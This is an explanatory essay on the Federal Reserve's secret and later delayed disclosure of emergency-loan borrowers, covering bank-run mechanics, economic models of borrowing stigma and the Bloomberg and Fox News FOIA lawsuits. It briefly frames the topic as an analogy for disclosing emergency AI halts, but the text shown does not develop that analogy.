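# Delayed public disclosure of emergency central bank lending, and whether the same delay would suit emergency AI halts

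## What is emergency central bank lending, and why were borrowers' names kept secret?

Central banks make emergency loans to banks and other financial firms that cannot raise cash from anyone else. The borrower pledges assets as security and repays the loan with interest after anything from a night to a few months. Most central banks do not publish borrowers' names, because depositors may take the news of a loan as a warning and withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve ("the Fed"), the central bank of the United States, also kept the names secret until 2010. During the financial crisis of 2007-2009 it lent far more than usual. Its secrecy drew criticism, and the news organisations Bloomberg and Fox News sued for the names. In 2010 Congress chose lagged disclosure for later loans, which means the Fed must publish the names, but only after a set period. Anyone writing rules for AI halts (emergency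 orders or decisions to stop training, testing or deploying an AI system) would face a similar choice.

### How a sound bank runs out of cash

A bank takes in money that its customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of it out for years. Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans to households and firms, and owes its depositors $90 million. The $10 million difference between what it has and what it owes belongs to its owners. In an ordinary week, some customers withdraw money and others deposit it, and the bank has more than enough cash.

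Then a rumour spreads and depositors ask for $15 million. The households and firms are all paying on time, but the bank cannot make them repay early. It can sell the loans, but a buyer who must decide by tomorrow has no time to examine them and offers only 80 cents on the dollar. If every depositor now demands repayment, the bank raises $72 million from the sale, adds its $10 million in cash, and is still $8 million short, even though it owned $10 million more than it owed at the start of the week.

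Whoever withdraws last bears that shortfall, so everyone has a reason to withdraw early. A run is a rush by depositors or other short-term lenders to withdraw before others do. It can begin at a bank with good assets, because a depositor who trusts the bank's loans may still expect others to withdraw. A large lender, such as a money market fund that lends to the bank overnight, can run simply by declining to lend again the next morning.

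The bank in the example began the week illiquid and ended it insolvent. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve's Discount Window* (2024) gives the usual definitions: an illiquid bank cannot get cash, while an insolvent bank has assets worth less than its liabilities. Forced sales can turn an illiquid bank into an insolvent one.

A central bank acts as a lender of last resort when it lends to sound institutions that cannot raise cash elsewhere. In the example, the central bank could take the $90 million of loans as collateral and lend the bank 90 percent of their value, or $81 million. Combined with the bank's own $10 million, this would be enough to pay every depositor in full. The bank would repay the central bank as the households and firms repaid their loans, and its owners would keep their stake, less the interest. The gap between the value of the collateral and the loan,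 which bankers call a haircut, protects the central bank if the collateral turns out to be worth less than it seemed.

All this assumes that the central bank can tell a sound bank from an insolvent one, which is hard in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020), a history of the Fed's emergency powers, describes officials in 2008 judging solvency in haste while the value of every asset was falling, with no way to know whether the fall would last. In the spring of 2023, three large American banks borrowed from the Fed and failed anyway. One of them, First Republic, borrowed $109 billion on terms meant for healthy banks, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it remained eligible for those terms until three days before it failed. Outsiders know less than the central bank, so when they hear that a bank has borrowed, they cannot easily tell whether it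 is insolvent or only short of cash.

### The Federal Reserve's two ways of lending

The Federal Reserve describes its Board of Governors in Washington as a federal agency that answers to Congress and oversees twelve regional Reserve Banks, which make the loans. Federal Reserve History's *The Fed's Structure* describes the Reserve Banks as separate corporations, each with its own board of directors. This division later mattered in the lawsuits because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to federal agencies' records unless an exemption applies.

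The permanent channel is the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve makes short-term, secured loans to banks. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Open for Business* (2025), the name dates from when banks sent representatives to a teller window at the Reserve Bank. Much of the borrowing is routine. For example, a bank may borrow because a payment arrived late and its account at the Fed would otherwise be overdrawn overnight.

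From 2003 until August 2007, a sound bank could borrow overnight from the Fed's discount window at 1 percentage point above the Fed's target for the rate at which banks lend to each other. The Fed set the price high so that banks would try the market first. When the market seized up, the Fed cut the margin to 0.5 percentage points and offered loans of up to 30 days from 17 August 2007, then cut it to 0.25 points and offered loans of up to 90 days from 16 March 2008, according to the New York Fed's *Understanding the Recent Changes to Federal Reserve Liquidity Provision* (2008).

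The other channel, for emergencies only, is section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932. It allows the Fed to lend beyond the banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". A section 13(3) facility is a temporary lending programme set up under this power. In 2008, at least five of the seven governors had to find that such circumstances existed. The borrower had to offer collateral that satisfied the Reserve Bank, and there had to be evidence that the borrower could not get enough credit from other banks. The Congressional Research Service counts 123 loans, worth $1.5 million in all, between 1932 and 1936, and no lending to non-banks from then until 2008. In November 2008, credit under section 13(3) reached $710 billion. The borrowers eventually repaid all of it with interest.

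Three of the crisis programmes recur in the dispute over names:

- The Term Auction Facility, which ran from December 2007 to March 2010, auctioned fixed amounts of longer loans to sound banks, and at its height banks owed $493 billion under it.
- The Primary Dealer Credit Facility, open from March 2008 to February 2010, made overnight loans to primary dealers, the securities firms and banks with which the Fed regularly trades.
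- The Term Securities Lending Facility, open over the same period, lent those dealers Treasury securities for about a month in exchange for assets that were harder to sell, up to a peak of about $236 billion.

The amounts for the two auction programmes come from Weinberg's *Federal Reserve Credit Programs During the Meltdown*. Weinberg puts the peak of the Primary Dealer Credit Facility at $130 billion, while the Congressional Research Service puts it at $146.6 billion. Weinberg also notes that the Fed created the Term Auction Facility under its ordinary power to lend to banks, not under section 13(3), so its loans were legally discount window loans.

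### Totals every week, names almost never

Anyone could follow the size of the Fed's lending during the crisis. Each Thursday, the Fed published a balance sheet showing the amount outstanding in each programme. The New York Fed explained this in a footnote in May 2008 and added that the identities of the borrowing institutions "will not be made public".

The Fed had the names. It recorded each bank's discount window borrowing at the close of every business day, in thousands of dollars, and used the figures to prepare the weekly totals. The Federal Reserve's *Report of Discount Window Borrowings*, a technical description of these records, states that "Microdata are confidential." According to Labonte (2014), in *Federal Reserve*, the Fed also withheld the collateral and terms of individual loans, and whether it had made or lost money on them.

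The secrecy had exceptions. The Fed and the Treasury openly arranged rescues of individual firms, including the investment bank Bear Stearns, whose takeover the Fed supported with a $29 billion loan, and the insurer AIG, which received an $85 billion credit line. Such rescues are hard to conceal, and they are partly meant to show the firm's creditors that help has come. The Fed also persuaded large banks, at times, to announce that they had borrowed. Otherwise, the names of borrowers from the discount window and the broad facilities stayed secret until Congress and the courts changed the rule.

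As the crisis went on, the Fed published more about its lending but still did not name borrowers. From June 2009 it issued a monthly report on the number of borrowers in each programme, how concentrated the lending was, and the quality of the collateral. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, had announced a review of disclosure that February. In *Federal Reserve Policies to Ease Credit* (2009), he started from the principle that the public has a right to know and that the Fed must justify each refusal by clear criteria. His criteria included "the need to ensure the effectiveness of policy", and the case for keeping names secret rested largely on that one.

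### The case for secrecy

The Fed's argument, as Labonte describes it, is that naming borrowers harms both the bank that borrows and the financial system. Investors and depositors who learn of the loan assume that the bank is weak and withdraw their money, so the bank may lose more cash than it borrowed. Banks that fear this reaction avoid the central bank even when they need a loan, and a lender of last resort cannot stop a panic if no bank will borrow from it. Economists call this reluctance to borrow for fear of seeming weak "stigma", and the expectation of a run is enough to cause it.

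Secrecy did not remove stigma, however. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011), in *Is There Stigma to Discount Window Borrowing?*, compared banks' bids at the Term Auction Facility with the discount window rate. For 28-day loans, the two programmes required the same collateral and were open to the same banks, so a bank had no ordinary reason to bid above the discount window rate. Yet between December 2007 and September 2008, an average of 56 percent of bidders did. The Fed published no borrowers' names from either programme, but Armantier and colleagues conclude that banks still feared the market might work out who had borrowed from the discount window.

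The Fed had designed the auction with this fear in mind. Many banks bid at the same time and the money arrived some days later, so taking part was poor evidence that a bank urgently needed cash. Borrowing from the discount window looked worse, because a bank asks on its own and receives the money the same day. How much borrowing reveals about a bank therefore depends on the design of the loan as well as the rule about names. The Congressional Research Service judges that stigma was largely not a problem at the section 13(3) facilities of 2008, but adds that borrowers then expected confidentiality and later borrowers could not.

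A serious objection to secrecy is that it prevents the public from seeing whether the Fed favours some firms over others. Some critics would also welcome less Fed lending, so it matters little to them if stigma deters borrowers. Labonte replies that a government that thinks the programmes harmful would do better to close them than to keep them open and scare borrowers away. That seems right, but it does not address the worry about favouritism.

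Other central banks have mostly chosen confidentiality. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) transparency code for central banks accepts confidentiality in some areas, including emergency lending. According to *The evolution of central banks' lending operations* (2026), a survey in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, central banks prefer to report total use of their lending, and only a few name the borrowers.

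### Four choices in any disclosure rule

People arguing about transparency at the Fed often conflate four decisions that a legislature or central bank can make separately: what to disclose, to whom, when, and who may change the disclosure date.

A central bank can disclose anything from a single total to a full record of each loan, with the borrower, amount, interest rate and collateral. Labonte argues that totals are enough to answer most questions about the taxpayer's risk, the likely profit or loss, and the state of the financial system, whereas checking for favouritism requires the names. Totals can still reveal a borrower's identity, because heavy borrowing by one large bank may be visible as a jump in the published figure. For this reason, the Fed made its weekly figures for the individual Reserve Banks less detailed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

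Disclosure can be limited to a small audience instead of the whole public. A 2008 law required the Fed to report to two congressional committees its reasons for each use of section 13(3) and the terms, but did not require it to name borrowers. In 2009 Congress allowed its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, to examine the rescues of individual firms. The auditors had to keep the firms' documents confidential, but could not withhold them from members of the responsible committees who asked. Limiting disclosure this way lowers the risk of a run, but everyone else has to trust what the small audience says.

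A disclosure rule can set different dates for different facts. For a 2020 lending facility, the Federal Reserve (2020) promised to publish totals regularly while the facility was open and to delay other details only as long as necessary to keep borrowers from hesitating. The Bank of England delays even the totals for its discount window by five quarters. A 2010 US law requires the Fed to name discount window borrowers after about two years, and borrowers from a section 13(3) facility a year after the facility closes.

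A central bank may also have the power to move the disclosure date. Before 2010 the Fed could withhold its borrowers' names indefinitely unless a court or Congress intervened. It still chooses when to release the transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, which it does after five years; bills introduced in Congress in 2013 would have required it to release them after three. *Designing frameworks for central bank liquidity assistance* (2017), written by a group of central bankers for the Committee on the Global Financial System, accepts that transparency strengthens accountability but calls for flexibility in the timing of disclosure to protect financial stability. This flexibility can prevent disclosure in the middle of another panic, but it also lets a lender delay revealing a bad loan.

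## How could naming a borrower cause a run, and what does delay change?

Both sound and weak banks borrow from the central bank, so creditors who see a bank's name on a list of borrowers can't be sure which kind it is. They can only estimate how often each kind borrows and revise their opinion of the bank accordingly.

### What creditors learn from a name

In a hypothetical system of 100 banks, 10 are weak. Creditors know how many are weak but not which. In a bad month, 8 of the 10 weak banks and 9 of the 90 sound ones borrow from the central bank. Before the borrowers are named, creditors see a 10 percent chance that any given bank is weak. Once the central bank names the 17 borrowers, that chance rises to 8 in 17, or 47 percent, for each named bank and falls to about 2 percent for each of the other 83.

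Whether a creditor leaves when its bank has a 47 percent chance of being weak depends on what it could gain or lose by staying. Suppose an uninsured depositor earns 2 percent by leaving its money in a sound bank and loses 10 percent in a weak one. On average, it gains by staying only if the chance that the bank is weak is below about 17 percent. It therefore stays when the chance is 10 percent and withdraws when it is 47 percent, even though a named bank is more likely to be sound than weak. The nine sound banks then lose deposits along with the eight weak ones. After publication, each depositor also knows that the others have seen the same list, which is a further reason to withdraw early.

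Banks can foresee this. A sound bank can usually raise cash another way, such as by paying more in the market, and will do so if a central bank loan might start a run. A weak bank may have no alternative. Schulhofer-Wohl argues in *Anticipatory discount window stigma* that a bank in severe enough trouble would almost certainly rather borrow and face the consequences than fail. If sound banks borrow half as often while weak banks borrow as often as before, the list has 8 weak banks and an average of 4.5 sound ones, and the chance that a named bank is weak rises to 64 percent. The remaining sound borrowers then have a stronger reason to stay away, and if they all do, only weak banks are left on the list.

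Hu and Zhang (2025), in *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies*, find a worse version of this spiral in a formal model. When the weakest banks weaken further, the average borrower looks worse, so somewhat stronger banks that would have borrowed decide not to. Total lending can fall just as the need for it grows.

The spiral could also run in reverse. If 80 percent of sound banks borrowed too, the list would have 80 names, 8 of them weak, and a depositor would learn nothing from it. The Fed tried to encourage sound banks to borrow in August 2007, when officials told large banks that they would consider borrowing "a sign of strength". Citi, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wachovia each announced a $500 million loan. But as Hu and Zhang recount, the four also made clear that they did not need the money, which probably did little to reassure banks that did need it. Thirty days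 later, discount window borrowing had fallen back to $207 million.

How much stigma matters in practice is disputed. Scott (2026), in *Stigma and the Discount Window*, argues that banks may avoid the discount window because other lenders offer better terms, and that no study has shown stigma stopping a bank from taking a loan it needed to survive. Even if Scott is right, much of the mechanism still holds, because borrowing becomes a stronger sign of weakness whenever sound banks hesitate to borrow. But the criticism does suggest that stigma may mainly make funding more expensive for sound banks, and cause few extra failures among weak ones.

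### What a delay changes

Now suppose that the central bank makes the same 17 loans but publishes the names two years later. By then, four of the eight weak borrowers have recovered, two have failed and two are still weak. The nine sound borrowers are still sound. Two of the 15 surviving banks on the list are therefore weak, or 13 percent. This is below the depositor's limit of 17 percent, so the depositor does not withdraw.

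The list is still accurate, but it is now a poor guide to the banks' present condition. How much the delay protects borrowers depends on how quickly that condition changes. If none of the eight weak banks had recovered or failed, the chance would still be 47 percent, and the delay would only have postponed the run. A delay therefore helps a bank with a temporary shortage of cash more than it helps one with bad loans that take years to come to light. If the list is published during another panic, when depositors are more nervous, even a 13 percent chance may be enough to cause a run.

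A bank deciding whether to borrow from the central bank will also consider what happens when its name is published. Suppose a sound bank needs $100 million for a month and would save half a percentage point, or about $42,000, by borrowing there. It believes that immediate publication has a 10 percent chance of raising its funding costs by $1 million. The expected cost is $100,000, so it does not borrow. If a delay cuts the chance to 2 percent, the expected cost falls to $20,000 and the bank borrows. But a bank that would save only $15,000 would still not borrow. Sound banks tend to save the least, because others will lend to them cheaply, so the remaining risk deters them first.

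The delayed list also becomes more dangerous when fewer sound banks borrow. If they had borrowed half as often in the example, the list two years later would have an average of 10.5 surviving banks, 2 of them weak. That share, 19 percent, is enough to make the depositor withdraw. Whether a given delay is safe can therefore depend on how many sound banks borrow, so a bank that expects the others to stay away has good reason to do the same.

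The expectation of stigma can do harm long before a crisis. To borrow quickly, a bank must already have signed a legal agreement and pledged collateral, and Schulhofer-Wohl notes that arranging to pledge ordinary loans can take several weeks. A bank that never expects to use the discount window may skip this work, then be unable to borrow enough if it changes its mind. At the end of 2023, most US banks and credit unions had pledged no collateral. Some of their fear may be of being identified before publication, which a later publication date would not prevent. But Fischer (2016), then the Fed's vice chairman, warned in *Discount Window Stigma* that some of the reporting requirements in the 2010 law "may worsen the stigma problem".

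### Why an auction can carry less stigma

The mix of weak and sound borrowers also depends on how the central bank lends. Hu and Zhang try to explain why banks preferred the Term Auction Facility to the discount window. In their model, each bank privately knows how likely it is to need cash suddenly, and it fails if it cannot meet that need. The discount window pays out at once, but the auction pays out three days later, and a bank may fail while it waits. Outsiders detect some borrowers and can tell which facility they used. A detected bank incurs a penalty, which is larger when the facility's average user is weaker.

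The weakest banks go straight to the discount window because they cannot risk waiting for the auction. Somewhat stronger banks bid in the auction and turn to the discount window if they lose. A third, stronger group bids but does not borrow if it loses, and the strongest banks use neither. The auction therefore has stronger users on average than the discount window and a smaller penalty, which attracts more strong banks. Some will bid above the discount window rate to avoid being classed with the weakest, as banks did in the crisis.

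The three-day wait is much of the reason the weakest banks stay out of the auction. If the auction paid out at once, they would bid too, taking money that might have gone to stronger banks and giving the auction a worse reputation. If the wait were very long, no bank would bid. Opening a second discount window at a higher price would not produce the same result as the auction. In the model, banks are indifferent between the two windows, and total lending is lower than with the cheaper window alone.

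The auction leaves the discount window worse off, with weaker borrowers than before, but it raises expected lending across the two facilities.

These results bear on what a central bank publishes as well as when. If outsiders could see that a bank had borrowed from the Fed but not whether it used the auction or the discount window, the auction would lose its reputational advantage, and no bank would pay extra to use it. Publishing the names of losing bidders could also discourage stronger banks from bidding. Hu and Zhang find that when the discount window is the only facility, more banks use it if they are less likely to be detected. This supports delaying publication as long as the delay keeps the names hidden, although the model does not include a publication date.

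### Ennis's case that stigma can be a by-product of success

*Interventions in markets with adverse selection* (Ennis 2018) starts from a market in which lenders cannot tell sound banks from weak ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 banks have a one-in-five chance of defaulting, the other 80 have a one-in-fifty chance, and a bank that defaults repays nothing. Lenders must then charge every bank 5.9 percent to break even. A sound bank with an investment that returns 4 percent will not borrow at that rate, so a worthwhile investment goes unfunded. As sound banks drop out, lenders must charge the rest still more, a problem economists call adverse selection.

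If the central bank lends to the 20 riskier banks, private lenders are left with the 80 safer ones and can charge 2 percent. The sound bank now borrows and invests. Because the policy works by drawing the riskier banks away, a loan from the central bank becomes a sign of risk. Ennis concludes that, in this model, "stigma should perhaps be considered a good thing".

In the simplest version of the model, the bad reputation does not harm the borrower, because the central bank lends it everything it needs. Ennis then lets the central bank lend only part of the money, so borrowers must raise the rest from private lenders who know about the first loan. When the central bank's share is small, its borrowers pay higher rates in the market than other banks, and those other banks pay more than the central bank charges. Economists often treat both patterns as evidence of stigma. When the central bank's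 share is large, its borrowers pay lower rates in the market than other banks, because they owe private lenders little and those lenders have first claim on the borrower's income.

That last assumption doesn't fit the Fed well, because the Fed takes collateral and so usually has a strong claim. If the central bank had first claim in the model, it could increase investment only by lending at a negative interest rate. Ennis replies that the position is less clear if you include the government's deposit insurance fund. A failing bank may use a discount window loan to pay its uninsured depositors, leaving the fund with a larger loss.

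In another outcome of the model, every bank that needs money goes to the central bank, and lenders take a request for a private loan as the sign of weakness. Theory alone therefore cannot settle what creditors will infer from a loan, because that depends partly on what they already expect. Ennis and Price (2020), in *Understanding Discount Window Stigma*, add that the main results would be comparable if there were only a chance of borrowers being detected, rather than everyone seeing who borrowed.

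### How secrecy might protect every bank

Gorton and Ordoñez (2016), in *Fighting Crises*, make the bolder argument that secrecy itself ends a crisis. In their model, each bank needs its single depositor's money to finance a project and holds an asset, such as a pool of mortgages, that may prove worthless. The depositor can pay to examine the asset and will withdraw if it is bad. Gorton and Ordoñez count the examination itself as a run, in which the depositor says "show me the money!" instead of "give me the money!"

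A depositor who doesn't examine a bank can lose money only if the project fails and the asset is also bad. The expected gain from an examination is the sum invested, multiplied by the chance that the project fails and by the chance that the asset is bad. Suppose the sum is $100, one project in five fails, and an examination costs $2. In ordinary times 5 percent of assets are bad, so the expected gain is $1, which is less than the cost. If house prices fall and the share of bad assets rises to 20 percent, the expected gain rises to $4. Every depositor then examines, and banks with bad assets lose funding for projects that were worth financing.

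The central bank now offers government bonds in exchange for the banks' assets and names no one. Suppose the half of the banks with the worse assets accept, and 15 percent of the assets at the other half are bad. Depositors do not know which half their bank is in. Examining a bank would gain them $3 if it kept its assets and nothing if it holds only safe bonds, so the expected gain is $1.50, less than the $2 cost. Depositors therefore stop examining all banks, including those that never borrowed. By secretly replacing half the assets, the central bank has raised the perceived quality of every bank.

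Stigma keeps a borrower from announcing that it now holds safe bonds. Admitting to borrowing would suggest that its assets are below average. Banks with below-average assets tend to have them again in the next period, when the bonds are gone, so the admission invites an examination later. The bank would also gain nothing from the announcement, because secrecy already protects it today. Banks that did not borrow keep quiet too, since a depositor who knew that a bank held no bonds would be more likely to examine it. Ordoñez calls secrecy "the end, not the means, of lending facilities" in the American Economic Association's *Quietly preventing a bank run* (2020).

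The haircut determines how many banks take part. At any given price, a bank with good assets gives up more than a bank with poor ones, so the banks with the best assets drop out first as the haircut rises.

| Haircut | Banks that borrow | Depositors |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | All | None examine |
| Low | Fewer as the haircut rises | None examine |
| Intermediate | A constant share | Examine more often as the haircut rises |
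| High | None | All examine |

The best haircut is the highest one at which no depositor examines their bank. It keeps the number of borrowers to the minimum needed. This matters because taxpayers must cover the bonds when a bank fails and its old asset does not raise enough money.

In this model, publishing the borrowers' names leads depositors to examine every bank missing from the list. They leave the named banks alone because they know those banks hold government bonds. With a suitable haircut, all the banks then borrow to get onto the list and the runs stop, but this costs taxpayers more than secrecy would. That advantage of secrecy holds only if the central bank sets the haircut well, and a secret programme with too high a haircut can do worse than a public one. The Fed instead argues that the named bank is the one that suffers.

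Gorton and Ordoñez's assumptions give reason for caution about delayed disclosure, though they do not study it. If poor assets persist, naming the borrowers after the crisis would impose the stigma that each bank had avoided by keeping quiet, and banks would consider this before borrowing.

Secret lending is much older than the Fed. Gorton and Ordoñez note that American banks' private clearing houses concealed which members they were helping during panics. In 1873, the journalist Walter Bagehot set out the best-known rule for a lender of last resort, which is to lend freely at a high rate against good collateral. The rule does not include secrecy, perhaps because the English system already provided it. Country banks borrowed from firms called discount houses, which could borrow from the Bank of England, so the public did not learn which bank had needed the money.

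### Does secrecy let weak banks off too lightly?

If creditors cannot tell weak banks from sound ones, they charge the weak banks too little. In the first example, a depositor at any of the ten weak banks thinks the bank has only a 10 percent chance of being weak, so the depositor leaves the money there. Supervisors have long hoped that disclosure would prevent this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Leverage Effect of Bank Disclosures* (2021) quotes an international committee of bank supervisors, which argued in 1998 that "the market will require a higher return" from a bank that seems riskier. If a bank expects to pay more for funding when it takes more risk, it has a reason to take less.

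Defenders of secrecy can answer that depositors in Gorton and Ordoñez's model are mistaken only about their own bank. They are right on average, because they know how many banks have borrowed and how good the remaining assets are as a group. But real depositors in 2008 had no such reliable averages. Gorton and Zhang (2025), in *Why Financial Crises Recur*, argue that banks need opacity to issue short-term debt at all, and that lawmakers are wrong to expect from banks the transparency that suits other markets. The article on CLS Blue Sky Blog questions whether disclosure restrains banks, and describes a model in which revealing a bank's risks leads it to borrow more and take more risk.

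Ordoñez accepts in the interview that secrecy may encourage banks to take riskier bets and politicians to spend public money more freely, but would correct those incentives directly rather than introduce "inefficient transparency". However, Gorton and Ordoñez take the quality of banks' assets as given, so their model excludes the possibility that banks become reckless because they expect a secret rescue. The model therefore cannot show that the benefits of secrecy outweigh the harm to discipline.

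*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2015) finds that disclosure improves credit markets but that bad news about a bank can start a run. A government that can afford to support the banks may be able to risk revealing more.

In the model in *Disclosure Policies, Bank Runs, and Managerial Incentives* (Botía Chaparro, 2017), a banker chooses between working and shirking. Shirking benefits the banker personally but makes a cash shortage more likely. If the central bank discloses its loans, investors can give the banker a reason to work by making pay depend on whether the bank had to borrow. But the central bank's loan must be repaid before the deposits, so depositors run when they learn of a large one. Secrecy prevents the run, but investors can no longer tie the banker's pay to the loan, so the banker may shirk.

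In Botía Chaparro's numerical example, a project costs 1 and returns 1.1, a shortage costs 0.1, and a forced sale raises only 0.8. A banker who shirks still has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a shortage. If working raises that chance to 85 percent, the banker shirks under secrecy because working makes too little difference, and the project's expected profit is 0.080, compared with 0.085 under disclosure. If working raises the chance to 95 percent, the banker works even under secrecy. Expected profit is then 0.095 with secrecy and 0.085 with disclosure, because secrecy avoids the run.

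A delay falls between these two policies. As Botía Chaparro describes it, a longer delay reduces the losses from runs but makes it costlier to keep bankers careful, and the best delay balances the two. In a later chapter of the same work, on the disclosure of banks' financial information in general, however, Botía Chaparro finds that a delay itself makes runs more likely. A delay is still worthwhile for banks whose assets grow slowly, but it reduces the value of banks whose assets grow fast. On that analysis, a law that sets one delay for every bank will suit some of them badly.

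## Why did the courts order the Federal Reserve to name its borrowers?

The courts ordered the Fed to name its borrowers because the FOIA exemption it relied on did not cover records of its own lending. They did not find that naming borrowers was safe. Bloomberg and Fox News had sued for the names under FOIA, which requires prompt release unless one of its nine exemptions applies. FOIA has no general provision for publishing a record after a set delay, so the judges had to choose between releasing the names and leaving them secret.

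### What Bloomberg asked for

Two Bloomberg reporters sent requests to the Fed's Board of Governors in the spring of 2008. On 7 April, Craig Torres asked for a list of the securities behind the loan that supported the takeover of Bear Stearns. On 21 May, Mark Pittman asked about the collateral that borrowers had posted between 4 April and 20 May at the discount window, the Term Auction Facility and the two programmes for primary dealers. The Southern District of New York's trial ruling, *Bloomberg L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2009), reproduces the eleven items in Pittman's request. They included the application forms, the names of the securities, the haircuts, the loan terms, any collateral the Fed had rejected and its reasons, and the outside firms that helped with the pricing.

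Pittman's questions were mostly about whether the Fed was taking good security for its loans, but the dispute came to centre on borrowers' names because the Board had lists of them in its files. Every weekday the Reserve Banks sent the Board data on their lending, which its staff compiled into lists of outstanding loans called Remaining Term Reports. The reports for the dates Pittman asked about came to 231 pages. They gave each loan's borrower, amount, programme, Reserve Bank district, and start and end dates, but not its interest rate, collateral or haircut. The Reserve Banks held most of the missing details, and the Board refused to search their files because it did not consider them its own.

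The Board turned down Torres's request on 30 September 2008. It had gathered more than 28,000 pages on Bear Stearns, but said none of them listed the securities and that only the New York Fed had such documents. It rejected his appeal on 7 November, and Bloomberg sued the same day, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*. The Board had not yet answered Pittman. On 9 December it offered him a document about a firm that sold pricing data to the Reserve Banks, and withheld the 231 pages under two FOIA exemptions.

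The Board's main defence was Exemption 4. Besides trade secrets, it covers commercial or financial information that is both "obtained from a person" and "privileged or confidential". An agency must satisfy every part of that description. A "person" can be a company but not a federal agency. Bloomberg conceded that the loan reports were financial, so the parties argued over whether the Board had obtained the information from a person and whether it was confidential. The Board also relied on Exemption 5, which protects memos within and between agencies that would be privileged in a lawsuit.

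### Two judges disagree

Fox News made two requests of its own in November 2008. According to the Second Circuit's *Fox News Network, LLC v. Board of Governors* (2010), it asked for the names of all borrowers since August 2007 and their collateral, and for the amount and collateral of each loan in September and October 2008. The Board found 6,186 pages and withheld them all. Fox sued in the same Manhattan court as Bloomberg. Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled for the Board on 30 July 2009, but Judge Loretta Preska ruled for Bloomberg on 24 August.

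Judges Hellerstein and Preska disagreed first about where the information came from. In *Fox News Network, LLC v. Board of Governors* (S.D.N.Y. 2009), Hellerstein reasoned that a bank decides how much to borrow and what collateral to offer, so these facts come from the bank even if the Fed writes them down. Preska thought that only the names could have come from the borrowers, and that the Reserve Banks had generated everything else.

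Both judges considered an older case in which the *Buffalo Evening News* sought details of government loans to small businesses after an ice storm and a blizzard. The judge in that case had ruled that the lending agency generated the information itself. Preska followed that decision, but Hellerstein distinguished it because those borrowers' names were already public and borrowing after a blizzard carried no stigma. These differences affect how much harm disclosure might do, but they have little to do with who supplied the information, so Preska's reading seems better on this point.

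The judges also disagreed about harm. Under the precedents of the time, information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of whoever supplied it. The Board argued that disclosure would endanger borrowers, and in the Bloomberg case one of its senior economists, Brian Madigan, submitted a statement about stigma and the runs it could cause.

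Hellerstein, who had similar statements before him, wrote that the Board's fears "cannot be dismissed", and extended the protection even to loans that banks had repaid months earlier. Preska wanted evidence that the harm was imminent and that competitors would use the information against the borrower. She called the Board's account conjecture and described looking weak as "an inherent risk of market participation". A run does not fit her definition of harm well, because the money is withdrawn by depositors and lenders rather than rival banks. Her ruling is therefore poor evidence that runs were unlikely, since the Board had only failed to prove a particular kind of harm.

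Preska gave no weight to the Fed's understanding with borrowers that it would keep their names secret, since an agency cannot create an exemption by promising one. She also told the Board to search the New York Fed files that the Board's own regulations classed as Board records. The Board had five business days to hand over the 231 pages, but it appealed, and the order did not take effect during the appeal.

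### Why a loan is the government's own act

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard both cases on 11 January 2010 and decided them on 19 March. By then the Clearing House Association, a group of large banks, had joined the Bloomberg case on the Board's side. The Board no longer relied on Exemption 5, so only Exemption 4 remained.

Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs's opinion for the Second Circuit in *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010) depends on the difference between a loan application and a loan. Suppose a bank asks its Reserve Bank for $200 million for a week and offers mortgage bonds as collateral. The Reserve Bank obtains everything on the application from the bank. Approving the request creates a new fact, that the Reserve Bank has lent $200 million until a certain date. Anyone who reads the record of the loan can infer what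 the bank asked for, but the record describes what the Reserve Bank did. Jacobs concluded that the government cannot obtain from outsiders "information as to its own acts and doings".

The Board argued that the Reserve Banks had no real choice because they lent as a matter of course to any qualifying bank that asked, so the borrower in effect set the terms. Jacobs answered by citing Madigan's own statement that staff reviewed each request, verified the collateral and entered the loan in their systems "if approved". He added that even if approval had been automatic, there was no loan until the Reserve Bank granted one.

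Other courts had applied Exemption 4 to figures that an agency calculated from a company's data, such as a ratio. Jacobs accepted that the exemption still applies when an agency slightly reprocesses what a company has told it, but he thought a decision to lend was different.

The Department of Justice later argued that this line was too sharp. A borrower's name comes from the borrower, and the amount and dates of a loan largely repeat what the bank requested. The department argued in its brief that the name is sensitive because a list of borrowers reveals which banks applied to the discount window. This describes the difficulty fairly, because the same list shows both that a bank asked for help and that the Fed gave it. The bank's interest in hiding its request therefore conflicts with the public's interest in knowing what the Fed did with its lending power. Jacobs favoured disclosure, relying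 on the rule that courts must read FOIA's exemptions narrowly.

### Why the court would not let the Fed protect its programmes

The Board also argued that it had obtained the information from the Reserve Banks, and that they were "persons" too. Preska had pointed out that this was inconsistent with the Board's case under Exemption 5, which treated the loan reports as memos within or between agencies. Jacobs left the Reserve Banks' status undecided and asked whether the information would be confidential if they were persons. The Board claimed that disclosure would make its lending programmes less effective, not that the Reserve Banks had competitors who might benefit from it.

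Two other federal appeals courts had accepted this kind of argument under the "program effectiveness" test. If the Second Circuit had adopted that test and treated the Reserve Banks as persons, the Board could have won even though the loan terms did not come from the borrowers.

Jacobs rejected the test, relying on *FOMC v. Merrill*, a 1979 Supreme Court case. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the Fed's monetary policy, sent monthly instructions to the New York Fed and wanted to publish each one only after it was no longer in effect. It argued that Exemption 5 allowed an agency to delay the release of internal memos if immediate release would undermine its policy. The Supreme Court replied that this argument "proves too much", because an agency could use it to withhold any memo it thought better unpublished, leaving little of FOIA's requirement of prompt disclosure. Jacobs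 thought the program effectiveness test would give the Fed the same freedom.

Under *Merrill*, an agency could still delay publication if an established privilege covered the record. As Preska explained in her ruling, the Supreme Court also found that Exemption 5 gives limited protection to confidential commercial information that the government itself generates, at least while it is preparing to award a contract. The Supreme Court thought the FOMC's instructions might be similar enough to qualify and left that question to the trial court. The Board cited this part of *Merrill* in its case before Preska, but she replied that the loan reports contained only historic data and gave no guidance or instructions.

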